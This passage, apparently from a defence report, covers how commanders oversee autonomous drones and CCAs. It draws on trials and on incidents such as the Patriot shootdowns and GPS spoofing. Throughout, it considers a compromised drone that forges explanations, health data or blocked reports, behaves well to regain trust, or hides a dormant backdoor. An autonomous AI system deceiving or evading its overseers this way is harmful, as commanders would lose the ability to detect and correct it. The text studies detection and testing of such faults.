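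Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had people direct a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles at each of three levels of transparency. For each mission, a software planner recommended a preferred plan and an alternative. The researchers concluded that transparency made people more effective "without additional costs". This matters to an officer already short of time, because extra information could easily have slowed decisions or added to the workload.

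The planner in this experiment advised on the whole team. On a ship, a similar planner could run on a computer that the crew controls, separate from the drones. Its explanations would then still be useful if one drone were compromised, as long as the officer could see which recommendations relied on that drone's reports.

### When the reasons are false

These displays face the earlier objection that altered software can also generate the explanation. If an adversary turned drone 3 north, a plausible claim that it was following a possible boat might leave the officer worse off than no explanation would, because an unexplained turn would prompt questions.

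A machine's advice can easily sway people, even without a good explanation. *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, from UC Merced, describes simulated drone strikes in which participants made a choice, received advice from a robot and could then change their minds. Their first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time, but after the robot's unreliable advice, their final choices were right only about 50 per cent of the time.

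The best reply to the objection is that a detailed explanation gives the officer more claims to check. An adversary must then keep the drone's plan, reasons and predictions consistent with everything the ship can observe. How much this helps depends on the kind of claim:

| What the display shows | Example for drone 3 | How the officer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Current action and plan | Flying north to the corner of its sector | Compare its course on the ship's radar |
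| Reasoning | Its camera has found a possible boat | Send drone 2 to look at the same place |
| Prediction | It will reach the corner at 14:20 | See where radar places it at 14:20 |
| Uncertainty | It has a 70% chance of identifying the boat | Compare many such estimates with the outcomes |

An aircraft's estimate of its own uncertainty is the hardest of its claims to check, because no single outcome can disprove a 70 per cent estimate. The other claims are easier to check, but only if the operator has an independent channel to check them against.

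Scielzo and Lin built a display that allowed a partial check of this kind. It combined the sensor data of four CCAs into a confidence score for each possible target, and under the rules participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. In some missions the scores were misleading. Participants could check a score against the data from each aircraft, and afterwards they received a report on whether they had been right.

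Suppose the combined score were a simple average. If three sound drones each gave 75 per cent and a compromised drone gave 100, the average would be 81 per cent, just enough to recommend an attack. An officer who saw only the average would not know that the recommendation depended on one drone. An officer who saw the separate scores would know this, but could not be sure that the drone's score was false, because the drone might have had a better view.

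Scielzo and Lin also asked participants to rate their trust on a five-point scale throughout each mission, with a reminder that blinked after 45 seconds. These ratings were informative about how people responded to the system. Participants also wore a wrist sensor, but the simulator's metal shell caused so much data loss that only the heart-rate data were usable. A ship's crew could use trust ratings to notice when an officer has become suspicious or complacent, but the ratings give no evidence about whether the drone is sound.

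### Restoring trust after a failure

Once a fault has passed, the officer may need to rely on the drone again. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Repair in Human-Swarm Teams*, simulated swarms with internal and external faults and tested a program that corrected the resulting behaviour. Trust in the corrected swarm was higher than in a faulty swarm but lower than in a normal one. For an ordinary fault, this partial recovery seems reasonable, since a drone that has failed once may fail again.

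Better behaviour is much weaker evidence after a suspected attack. If an adversary still controls drone 3, they can return it to its patrol line and keep it performing well until the officer trusts it again. A long good record can also make people less likely to catch wrong decisions. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (2020), people who worked with a more reliable swarm accepted more of its correct decisions but rejected fewer of its wrong ones.

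The officer should therefore restore trust according to the cause of the failure. If it was spoofing, drone 3 can resume its patrol once it has left the affected area and its reported position matches radar again. If someone may have altered its software, the crew would have to reinstall it from a trusted copy, confirm that the reinstallation had worked, and do the same for every other drone the attack could have reached.

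## Flight tests and field exercises with one commander and many machines

Most of the operators in the last two sections used simulators, which leave out flat batteries, lost radio contact and drones that get in each other's way. OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), tested whether one person could direct a large group of robots despite these problems. It held its exercises in mock towns where soldiers train for urban combat. The last one, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, is probably the largest documented trial of one person directing many robots.

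### Ordering a task instead of a route

Two teams built separate systems for OFFSET. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, describe the one called CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics). Its commander works in a virtual-reality model of the town and issues tactics, which are ready-made group tasks such as surveying a building. Software then turns each tactic into flights:

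1. The commander picks a building, or starts one phase of a plan that the team wrote before the mission.
2. A central program, the dispatcher, chooses the nearest free drones with the right equipment, unless the commander has named particular ones. A survey needs five drones: four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.
3. Each drone climbs to a random height between 25 and 50 metres and plans its own path to the building.
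4. The drones descend, sometimes to about five metres above the ground, and look for printed tags that stand for entrances, bombs or important people. They then fly back to where they took off.
5. If a drone's battery runs low, it flies home and the dispatcher can send another to continue the task.

If the officer's sea patrol worked this way, the officer would order a watch on the eastern sector without necessarily knowing that drone 3 would carry it out or which route it would take. CCAST's path planner makes random choices, so two working drones with the same task may take different routes, and an odd route is weak evidence of a fault. The officer could still check the outcome on radar, because a drone assigned to watch the eastern sector should appear there.

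CCAST's commander monitors the vehicles through telemetry, which each vehicle sends over a mobile-phone (LTE) network to the dispatcher. The dispatcher passes it to the commander's display and to the other vehicles. A building or a tree can cut a drone off from the base station, so the system has to tolerate gaps. Lost contact is therefore a poor warning sign in a town like this, because a drone jammed by an adversary would leave the same gap as one that flew behind a tall building.

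### One operator and four other roles

The defence company Northrop Grumman built the other system. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) claims that it lets one operator control more than 150 vehicles, and reports that in November 2021 one user controlled 174 (84 aircraft and 90 ground robots). The operator orders tactics by sketching and making gestures on a touchscreen, laptop or virtual-reality display. When the operator orders an "overhead scan", for example, the software divides an area into regions and sends drones to search them.

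The ratio counts only the operator. Over five large exercises, the team divided the human work into five roles:

- The swarm commander sets the objectives and changes the plan, but does not direct the vehicles.
- The swarm operator turns the plan into tactics and tells the commander what the vehicles find.
- The swarm health engineer watches the radio network and the condition of individual vehicles, and fixes problems remotely.
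- The field operations officer is responsible for launch, recovery, maintenance and safety.
- Field support staff recover the vehicles and prepare them for their next task.

Taranta and colleagues based this division on how much responsibility they found one person could handle. So the exercise is evidence that one person can give orders to 174 vehicles, but not that the same person can also look after them. The officer with four drones does the work of both the swarm commander and the swarm operator, and would benefit from a health engineer to take over the 15-second checks. But an engineer who watches telemetry will find a broken drone much more easily than a drone that forges its health data.

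These ratios are far above the fan-out figures calculated earlier because one order can cover many vehicles, which reduces the operator's time per vehicle. The time needed to check each vehicle does not fall in the same way. At 15 seconds each, checking 150 vehicles would take 37.5 minutes, but CCAST's drones can fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on one battery. In five minutes, an officer could check 20 of the 150, with a 13 per cent chance of including a single compromised vehicle.

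### Vehicles available and vehicles in the air

CCAST's fleet at the last exercise had 183 vehicles: 44 ground robots and 139 drones. The team had planned for at least 250. The total is the number of vehicles available, not the number one person directed at once, and the mix in use changed from shift to shift.

The size of the launch area was one limit on how many vehicles the team could use. The vehicles were cheap, from about $750 to $3,900 each, and their satellite positioning could be off by up to five metres. During planning, the team tried to fit 240 vehicles into an area of 37 by 41 metres. Only 206 fitted, even with drones at the minimum safe distance of two metres apart. Earlier exercises had shown that avoiding congestion often took twice the minimum spacing. With drones four metres apart, the same area would hold roughly 100 of them and no ground robots.

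Batteries also limited how many drones could fly at once. A shift could last three and a half hours, and people had to change the batteries by hand. The average number of drones in the air equals the number launched per minute multiplied by the length of a flight in minutes. If each flight lasts 15 minutes and the ground crew can prepare two drones a minute, an average of about 30 drones are in the air, even if the fleet is larger. Keeping all 139 in the air would take more than nine battery changes a minute.

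The table compares these figures with two earlier results that Taranta and colleagues cite.

| Trial | People directing | Vehicles | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier research on controlling several robots | 1 | 8 to 12 | Robots one operator could command at once |
| Drone flights published in 2016 | 2 | 50 | Drones under simultaneous control |
| Northrop Grumman, November 2021 | 1 | 174 | Aircraft and ground robots under one user |
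| CCAST, November 2021 | 1 | 183 | Every vehicle in the team's fleet |

The *GURU* field study of one person with 100 robots also came from CCAST's work at the last OFFSET exercise. The commander completed the missions despite being overloaded. This study is better evidence about a commander's limits than fleet size is, but the commander had extensive support and was not also checking whether each robot's reports were true.

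### Blocked drones and lost drones

Brown and Adams studied congestion, which occurs when vehicles get in each other's way. A drone marks itself as blocked when it cannot find a clear path, then hovers and keeps trying. If its battery runs low before it finds one, it flies home, possibly without having done anything useful. They recorded how often drones were blocked and for how long, counting blocks less than ten seconds apart as one. The commander can move a blocked drone to a slightly different height, or cancel its task and give it a new one.

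Research that Brown and Adams cite found that adding robots at first improved a swarm's overall performance, although each robot achieved less. Beyond a certain size, the whole swarm did worse. One person may therefore be able to command more vehicles than are worth launching.

Because each drone reports its own blocks, a compromised drone could also falsify the record. It could hover near a building it was supposed to survey, report that it was blocked and return with a low battery, just as an uncompromised drone might. The dispatcher could check each report against the positions of nearby vehicles and buildings, and look more closely at any drone that often reported blocks in open air.

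Vehicle losses in OFFSET are hard to count because some were temporary. Some of DARPA's tags represented bombs or armed enemies that could "neutralise" a drone. A neutralised drone gave up its task and flew back to the launch area, where a mobile medic could later revive it. It was lost to the mission but undamaged, whereas a drone that crashed might be lost for good. Neutralisation is also easy for a commander to understand because the drone visibly stops work, while a compromised drone may keep working and send false results.

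### From a tablet to a built-in interface

The Air Force's CCA flights involve far fewer vehicles than OFFSET, but they are closer to the officer's situation because the commander directs fast jets that may carry missiles. In the first of these flights, on 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20, uses the older jet drone as a stand-in for CCA. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that the tablet worked with a computing module that makes it easier to add new software to the F-22.

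According to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*, a General Atomics vice-president has admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard. This affects security as well as convenience, because a pilot who struggles to give an order has even less time to check how the drone carries it out.

SlashGear reports that the makers replaced the tablet with control software on the F-22 for a second flight, at Edwards Air Force Base in February 2026. According to AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026), the pilot used an interface called Bashi to order the MQ-20 to manoeuvre, move its waypoints, patrol and engage simulated threats. But Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) reports that Bashi was aboard the drone, which is hard to reconcile with a pilot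 using it in the cockpit.

The orders in this flight varied widely in how much they left the drone to decide. Moving a waypoint specifies where the drone should go, so the pilot can quickly see whether it obeys. An order to engage a threat leaves the drone to choose its path and timing, and many responses could be correct. An order that covers more saves more time, but its result is harder to check.

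Air Force Times describes a continuous exchange of tactical messages between the two aircraft. The pilot could follow what the drone was doing from these messages, but they came from the drone's own systems and so were not an independent source. At close range, a fighter pilot can also look at the drone or track it on the fighter's radar. An officer on a ship 80 kilometres from a drone can only use radar, and only if the drone is within its range.

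### One pilot directs one CCA

A CCA does not need a fighter pilot to command it. Air Force Times reports that an operator on the ground controlled a YFQ-42A, the CCA built by General Atomics, for more than four hours of flight in February 2026. D'Urso (2026) notes in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that crewed fighters flew beside both CCA types during the summer but did not control them, so a photograph of a fighter and a CCA in formation does not prove that the fighter pilot is in command.

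In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot commanded a YFQ-44A, an autonomous aircraft made by the defence company Anduril. In an announcement quoted by D'Urso, the Air Force compares the pilot, who gives "high-level tactical directives" rather than steering the aircraft, to an American football quarterback. The YFQ-44A's software worked out how to carry out the orders, as ExecutiveGov reports, and performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

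Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose the specific manoeuvres, the simulated tasks or the autonomy software. The software company Shield AI later said that its Hivemind program had carried out the pilot's directives, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. Neither Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026) nor ExecutiveGov's report describes what the pilot's display showed.

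That missing detail affects how much the flight shows, because a flight with an uncompromised drone could succeed equally well with or without an independent channel on the display, such as a track from the F-22's radar. The success therefore does not show which display a pilot would need if the drone were compromised.

### Several CCAs in formation

On 26 October 2026, several CCAs flew as a group and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which relays a Defense News report, says Hivemind helped them do this. Shield AI did not give the number or type of aircraft, and the article does not identify who commanded them. Defense Daily describes the formation flight as separate from the test with the F-22 pilot. The October flights therefore showed a pilot directing one CCA and software coordinating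 several, but the published accounts do not describe an identified pilot commanding a group.

Lockheed Martin says in *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance* that a pilot in an F-22 or F-35 can direct several drones from a tablet. The company says it has demonstrated the interface, but that is weaker evidence than a flight with several real drones, because an interface can control simulated ones.

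Formation flight also changes what a commander can check. Suppose drone 3 belongs to a group that receives one order and divides the work itself. If drone 3 moves to the rear, the commander may not know whether it chose that place, the other drones assigned it, or an adversary moved it. The software could record each assignment immediately and send a copy to the ship through every drone. The commander could then check whether drone 3 was where its teammates expected, but this would not help if all of them ran the same altered software.

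### Who chose to fire

The YFQ-44A fired its first missile over the Mojave Desert in July 2026, on a person's order. According to the Air Force's release, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, only a human operator can decide to fire a weapon, and "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". Once the operator has decided, the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence by itself within limits a pilot has defined.

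*YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes a more detailed account that an Anduril executive gave the press, in which the company's software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. The executive called it a strike beyond line of sight. Neither account says whether the operator was in the air or on the ground. In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator was a gate, because the aircraft would not have fired without the order.

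The operator approved an attack on a track, a computer's record of where a target is and how it is moving. As with a false map, approval does not protect against a compromised drone that supplies a false track. The test could not show whether an operator would notice a false track, because the target was "digital" and existed only in software. Trevithick mentions that Turkish and Australian drones had fired at real target drones in December 2025, and at least the Australian shot and one of the Turkish shots were aimed at a physical aircraft. But firing at a known target on a friendly range does not test whether the commander can spot a false one either.

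The YFQ-42A followed in November 2026, firing a missile from its internal weapons bay. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* places the shot at a Navy range in California, and Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* that the target was again digital. Earlier flights with inert missiles served partly to ensure that the aircraft executed operators' commands precisely, according to the Air Force release that Rogoway (2026) quotes in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*.

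These checks are necessary because an aircraft that misreads a firing command is dangerous even without an adversary. However, they would not expose altered software or a backdoor that stayed dormant during the tests.

### Measuring pilots' trust in the air

None of the CCA announcements above includes a measure of pilot trust. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme set out to measure it while developing software for close air combat. In 2021, DARPA described flights in a two-seat L-29 jet trainer that the University of Iowa had fitted with sensors. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out the software's control commands, so it seemed to the pilot in the back seat that the software was flying the jet. That pilot meanwhile worked on a separate battle-management task.

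The researchers recorded the back-seat pilot's physiological responses and gaze. A pilot who kept looking outside to check what the aircraft was doing probably trusted the software less than one who concentrated on the battle. These recordings improve on a questionnaire by measuring what pilots do while they are busy. The pilot's choice of where to look also resembles the officer's choice between checking drone 3 and attending to everything else.

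However, pilots may also glance outside often because a turn is violent or the battle task has gone quiet. Heart rate rises with physical strain as well as with worry. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was calibrated. Researchers would have to vary how well the software flew and see whether the pilots' checking changed with it. The back-seat pilot could also look out the window for a reliable, independent check on the software.

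In later flights, the programme's software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock combat against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, and DARPA said they never had to switch the software off during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the software, but it is ambiguous about trust, since pilots may leave software alone because it is flying well or because they have failed to notice that it is not.

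### What a hidden compromised unit would add

The makers and the armed services are the main sources for all these trials, and both gain from good results because companies want contracts and the services have to justify their budgets. The Air Force intends to have 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032, and its 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million to buy them. These interests affect which flights they announce and which details they include, though they do not make the accounts false. Problems do become public, including the wrong turn that Search described and the crash of a YFQ-42A, which is covered in the next section.

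The military provides some outside scrutiny. *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026) reports that staff from the Air Force's operational test centre watched and collected data at a July 2026 exercise with YFQ-44As at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The exercise largely covered refuelling, loading weapons and relaunching the aircraft, and simulated scenarios alongside crewed aircraft.

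The Air Force's announcements of the CCA flights describe aircraft that did what their commanders ordered. They do not mention any test in which testers hid a compromised aircraft in the team without telling the commander. Armed forces may run such tests and keep the results secret, since adversaries would learn from a published failure which attacks work. But the announced flights cannot show whether a commander would find a compromised aircraft, because they did not include one.

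To run the test without risking a collision, testers could place a simulated drone among real ones and make it report a false position. Both OFFSET teams had software that could mix simulated and real vehicles in one exercise, and Taranta and colleagues designed their interface to treat the two alike. Testers would also need to simulate the independent channel, for instance by giving the radar operator a track of the drone's "true" position. For a real aircraft, a safety pilot like the one in the L-29 could fly a planned deviation and stop if it became dangerous.

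The commander should not know which drone is compromised, or whether any is. Some sessions should include no attack, so that testers can count how often the commander wrongly calls a drone compromised. Others should include an ordinary fault, to test whether the commander can tell it from an attack. The testers should record when the commander first voices suspicion, which independent source he or she consults, and what happens to the other drones' tasks in the meantime.

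Such a programme would need many sessions, because ten successes in a row would not rule out a high miss rate. Commanders who missed the compromised drone 26 per cent of the time would still find it in ten sessions out of ten about one time in twenty.

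## Incidents in which crews misread or lost control of their machines

Unlike the announced CCA flights, these accidents and attacks involved crews who did not know that anything was wrong. Some of the crews operated air-defence computers rather than drones, but they too had to decide whether to trust a machine's output. The same four questions apply to each case: what the crew could see, what was true, which independent channel existed, and when the truth came out.

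### A British jet that the computer took for a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, the crew of a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's computer tracks and classifies objects that its radar detects, and the crew's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, flying straight at the battery.

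The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles partly by how they flew and partly by their failure to answer an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

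The Tornado did not answer the challenge. Ground crew had checked its encrypted IFF before engine start and found it working, but the board concluded that it had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit warning did not show. A procedure existed for flying home without IFF, but the airmen could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have saved the Tornado, since a power failure could have disabled both forms.

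The crew's best independent source of information was battalion headquarters, which had a wider picture of the airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped the crew recognise the track as friendly.

Waiting could also have helped, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. But the crew had about a minute to decide, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. An officer can safely wait for more evidence on seeing drone 3 fly away from the ship, but may not be able to on seeing it dive towards the ship.

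The US and British findings came out in May 2004, nearly 14 months after the shootdown. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder, the classification criteria, the rules for opening fire and the crew's training. The British account is more useful for preventing another shootdown, because repairing one transponder would not stop the computer from misclassifying the next aircraft that failed to reply.

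The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that a control authority challenge every aircraft's IFF after take-off and confirm the reply. A ship could do the same with its drones. Otherwise, a drone might fly its patrol normally but lose its IFF without reporting the fault, and the ship might mistake it for an attacker when it returns.

### Two batteries that agreed on a missile

Eleven days after the Tornado's loss, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two accounts of the cause differ in important ways.

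The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary, which came out more than 20 months after the shootdown. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary does not explain how the operators confused a jet with a much faster missile.

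John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist and co-author of the air-defence primer on supervisory control, helped the Army assess both shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he says the F/A-18 shootdown began when radar interference created a track where no missile existed. After the Tornado's loss, units had put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a missile and found the F/A-18.

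The two accounts differ on whether the command centre ordered a launch or only preparation for one, and the public evidence does not settle the question. They also differ on discipline, though both may be right on this point. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, while a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

On either account, the batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than the crews supposed. Two Patriot radars with similar software may make the same error, and the command centre was interpreting those radars' reports and did not observe the jet independently.

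Hawley's account is also relevant to control by veto. The standby setting worked as a safeguard only while everyone remembered what would happen when it ended. A person who believes the machine is waiting for approval may release it by accident. If the officer's drones have a similar setting, the display should show whether the next order will only prepare a weapon or also fire it.

### Why the crews believed the computer

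Patriot's makers and users had reason to expect such mistakes. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown the computer misclassifying targets. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and warnings about it did not make it into operator training. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, its units developed a culture of firing early and trusting the system without question. Training emphasised drills over judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

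Hawley had warned about this kind of automation in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had a reason to see the shootdowns as confirmation. But outside reviewers reached similar conclusions. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq they instead faced large numbers of friendly aircraft. The board also found that IFF had performed very poorly and that Patriot batteries could be almost cut off from the rest of the air-defence system. In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

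The board counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties, but those two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US units. If Patriot had shot down only one friendly aircraft, that would still have been one engagement in ten. A rare error can account for a large share of alarms when real threats are also rare, as with the warnings of hijacked drones in the Duke experiment.

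Crews with the same training and doctrine also fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Doubting every track might have saved the three airmen but let a missile through, so the inquiries do not show that a more sceptical crew would always have done better. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, backed by better displays, training and communications.

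The Army has since taught operators to question the computer's classifications, and the Air Force kept the authority to approve Patriot shots. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer than before and that similar errors continued to occur in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Crews of other systems still make comparable mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy Super Hornets. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy published its findings a year later (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025).

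### Drones that stopped answering

*Hacking Drones* (Wesson and Humphreys, 2013) describes how a software problem cut the link between a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, and its operators on 2 August 2010. The operators received no reports from the aircraft. It should have returned to base, but it flew into restricted airspace around Washington instead. The operators regained control after about 30 minutes.

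These operators knew at once that they had lost control, but this did not help them get the drone back. The incident also weakens the case for relying on a fixed plan after a lost link, because software has to carry out the plan. Wesson and Humphreys add that a return-to-base plan assumes reliable navigation. A ship therefore needs radar coverage of the return route and a way to keep other aircraft clear of it.

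Losing a signal can be deadly even when the adversary sends no false information. In May 2012, a South Korean Camcopter S-100 drone crashed into its own control station, killing an engineer and injuring two operators. Wesson and Humphreys think North Korean jamming of satellite navigation most likely set off the events that led to the crash, including operator mistakes. In their account, the attack and human error both contributed, because the jamming created the conditions in which the mistakes mattered.

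### The RQ-170 and Iran's claim

In December 2011 Iran obtained an RQ-170, a US surveillance drone that the CIA was using. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) notes that the aircraft had only minor damage to its undercarriage, probably from a rough landing. An Iranian engineer claimed in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it head home on autopilot. According to the engineer, Iran then fed it false GPS coordinates so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it near its base in Afghanistan.

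Only the loss of the drone is established, though people often repeat this explanation as fact. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military GPS signals, which are very hard to imitate. They also report a conjecture that if Iran had also jammed the military signals, the drone might have fallen back on civilian ones. The drone's designers would have had to allow such a fallback, and no public evidence shows that they did.

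A fault could explain some of the same facts. The Fire Scout lost its link and did not follow its return instructions, with no adversary involved, and a similar failure near the border could have left the RQ-170 in Iran. The light damage is consistent with an automatic landing at the wrong place but does not show who or what sent the drone there. Neither Iran's account nor American silence is strong evidence, because Iran gained prestige from claiming a technical victory and the United States had good reason not to discuss a weakness in a secret aircraft.

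If the engineer was right, the operators would have seen the link drop and then received no more data from the drone, including its position. They would have needed some other way to track it. The public record does not establish whether they had one or when they learned where the aircraft had landed.

### The Texas demonstration

Six months after the loss of the RQ-170, University of Texas researchers tested how a drone would respond to false civilian GPS signals. The Department of Homeland Security had invited them to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They targeted the university's own small helicopter drone, worth about $80,000, as it hovered about 18 metres above the ground. Its satellite receiver and software were unmodified.

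The false signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot compensated by descending toward the desert floor until an operator took manual control. The software was sound and was working to hold the height it had been given.

An operator who trusted the drone's own position estimate would have thought the drone was too high, the opposite of what was happening. The obvious correction would have been to order it down, which would have hastened the crash. At an illustrative 2 metres per second, the drone would have reached the ground in nine seconds. Few officers could check the estimate with a radar operator in that time, although a drone patrolling at high altitude would allow longer.

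The drone also had an altimeter, but this did not protect it because the software combined the altimeter's readings with data from the satellite receiver. An extra sensor therefore does not necessarily give the officer an independent source of information. A display showing the altimeter reading beside the combined estimate could have revealed a disagreement between them.

The operator in the test could see the drone directly and so had an independent source of information about it. The people present also knew what was really happening throughout, because they had planned the attack. An officer on a ship would have neither advantage with a distant drone.

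The demonstration shows that false signals can misdirect a civilian drone, but it gives little support to Iran's claim about a military one. Shepard and colleagues achieved only short-term control, and stressed that making a drone crash is much easier than steering it precisely. They recommended that larger civilian drones pass laboratory tests in which the navigation system either resists a false signal or detects it, and that drones with detection also have a way to fly without GPS. Detection helps the officer even if the drone can't correct its position, because a report of doubtful navigation is a reason to check.

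### Malware on the ground at Creech

In September 2011 the US military found malware on computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews flew Predator and Reaper drones overseas. The discovery raised doubts about the commanders' own equipment rather than the aircraft. The magazine Wired, which broke the story that October, reported that the malware recorded the crews' keystrokes and kept returning after technicians removed it.

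In a milder account, the Air Force said that the malware stole log-in details, that it had infected a support network separate from the flight controls, and that pilots could still fly safely throughout. Neither account included a claim that the malware had changed a drone's course or falsified a crew's display. The case shows that malware can reach a drone base, but not that anyone used it to take over an aircraft.

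The drones kept flying as ordered, so the crews had nothing unusual to notice. Security monitoring of the computers revealed the infection, and the public learned of it within weeks. Watching the drones more closely would not have helped, because a program that only steals information does not change where they fly. For the same reason, the ship's radar would not have helped in a similar case at sea.

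If malware did falsify the officer's map, a second receiver could help to locate the fault. Suppose an escort ship receives drone 3's telemetry directly and displays it on a computer with different software. The officer could compare the two displays with radar:

| Officer's map | Escort's display | Radar | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol line | Patrol line | Eight kilometres north | Drone 3 |
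| Eight kilometres north | Patrol line | Patrol line | The officer's computer |
| Patrol line | Eight kilometres north | Eight kilometres north | The officer's computer |

This comparison shows where to begin but does not prove the cause, and a malicious update could affect both ships. The escort should answer by voice. If the officer's computer is at fault, the escort should take command of the drones, provided the handover doesn't depend on that computer.

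### The crash of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, one of the two CCA prototypes, crashed shortly after take-off from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed. The manufacturer, General Atomics, said that day in its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) that it would be premature to speculate about the cause.

Forty-five days later, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reported that a safety review had traced the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, the point at which its weight balances. An autopilot needs both values to predict how the aircraft will respond when a control surface moves. If either value is wrong, the autopilot may correct too much or too little, and an aircraft that has just taken off has little height in which to recover.

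The fault was in the autopilot, the software for basic flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that this software is separate from the mission software, which decides on manoeuvres after a human gives general directions. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) adds that the autopilot was a new design for this prototype. A display that showed the mission software's reasons might therefore not have revealed the fault, because those reasons could be sound even if the autopilot was faulty.

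Air & Space Forces Magazine does not describe what the operators saw before the crash. Even if they saw the aircraft behaving strangely, they could not have told from its behaviour alone whether a fault or an adversary was responsible, which the reviewers had weeks to investigate. A crew could check part of the calculation before take-off by weighing the aircraft, calculating its balance on a separate computer and comparing the results with the autopilot's values. This would catch a wrong value, but not software that misused a correct one.

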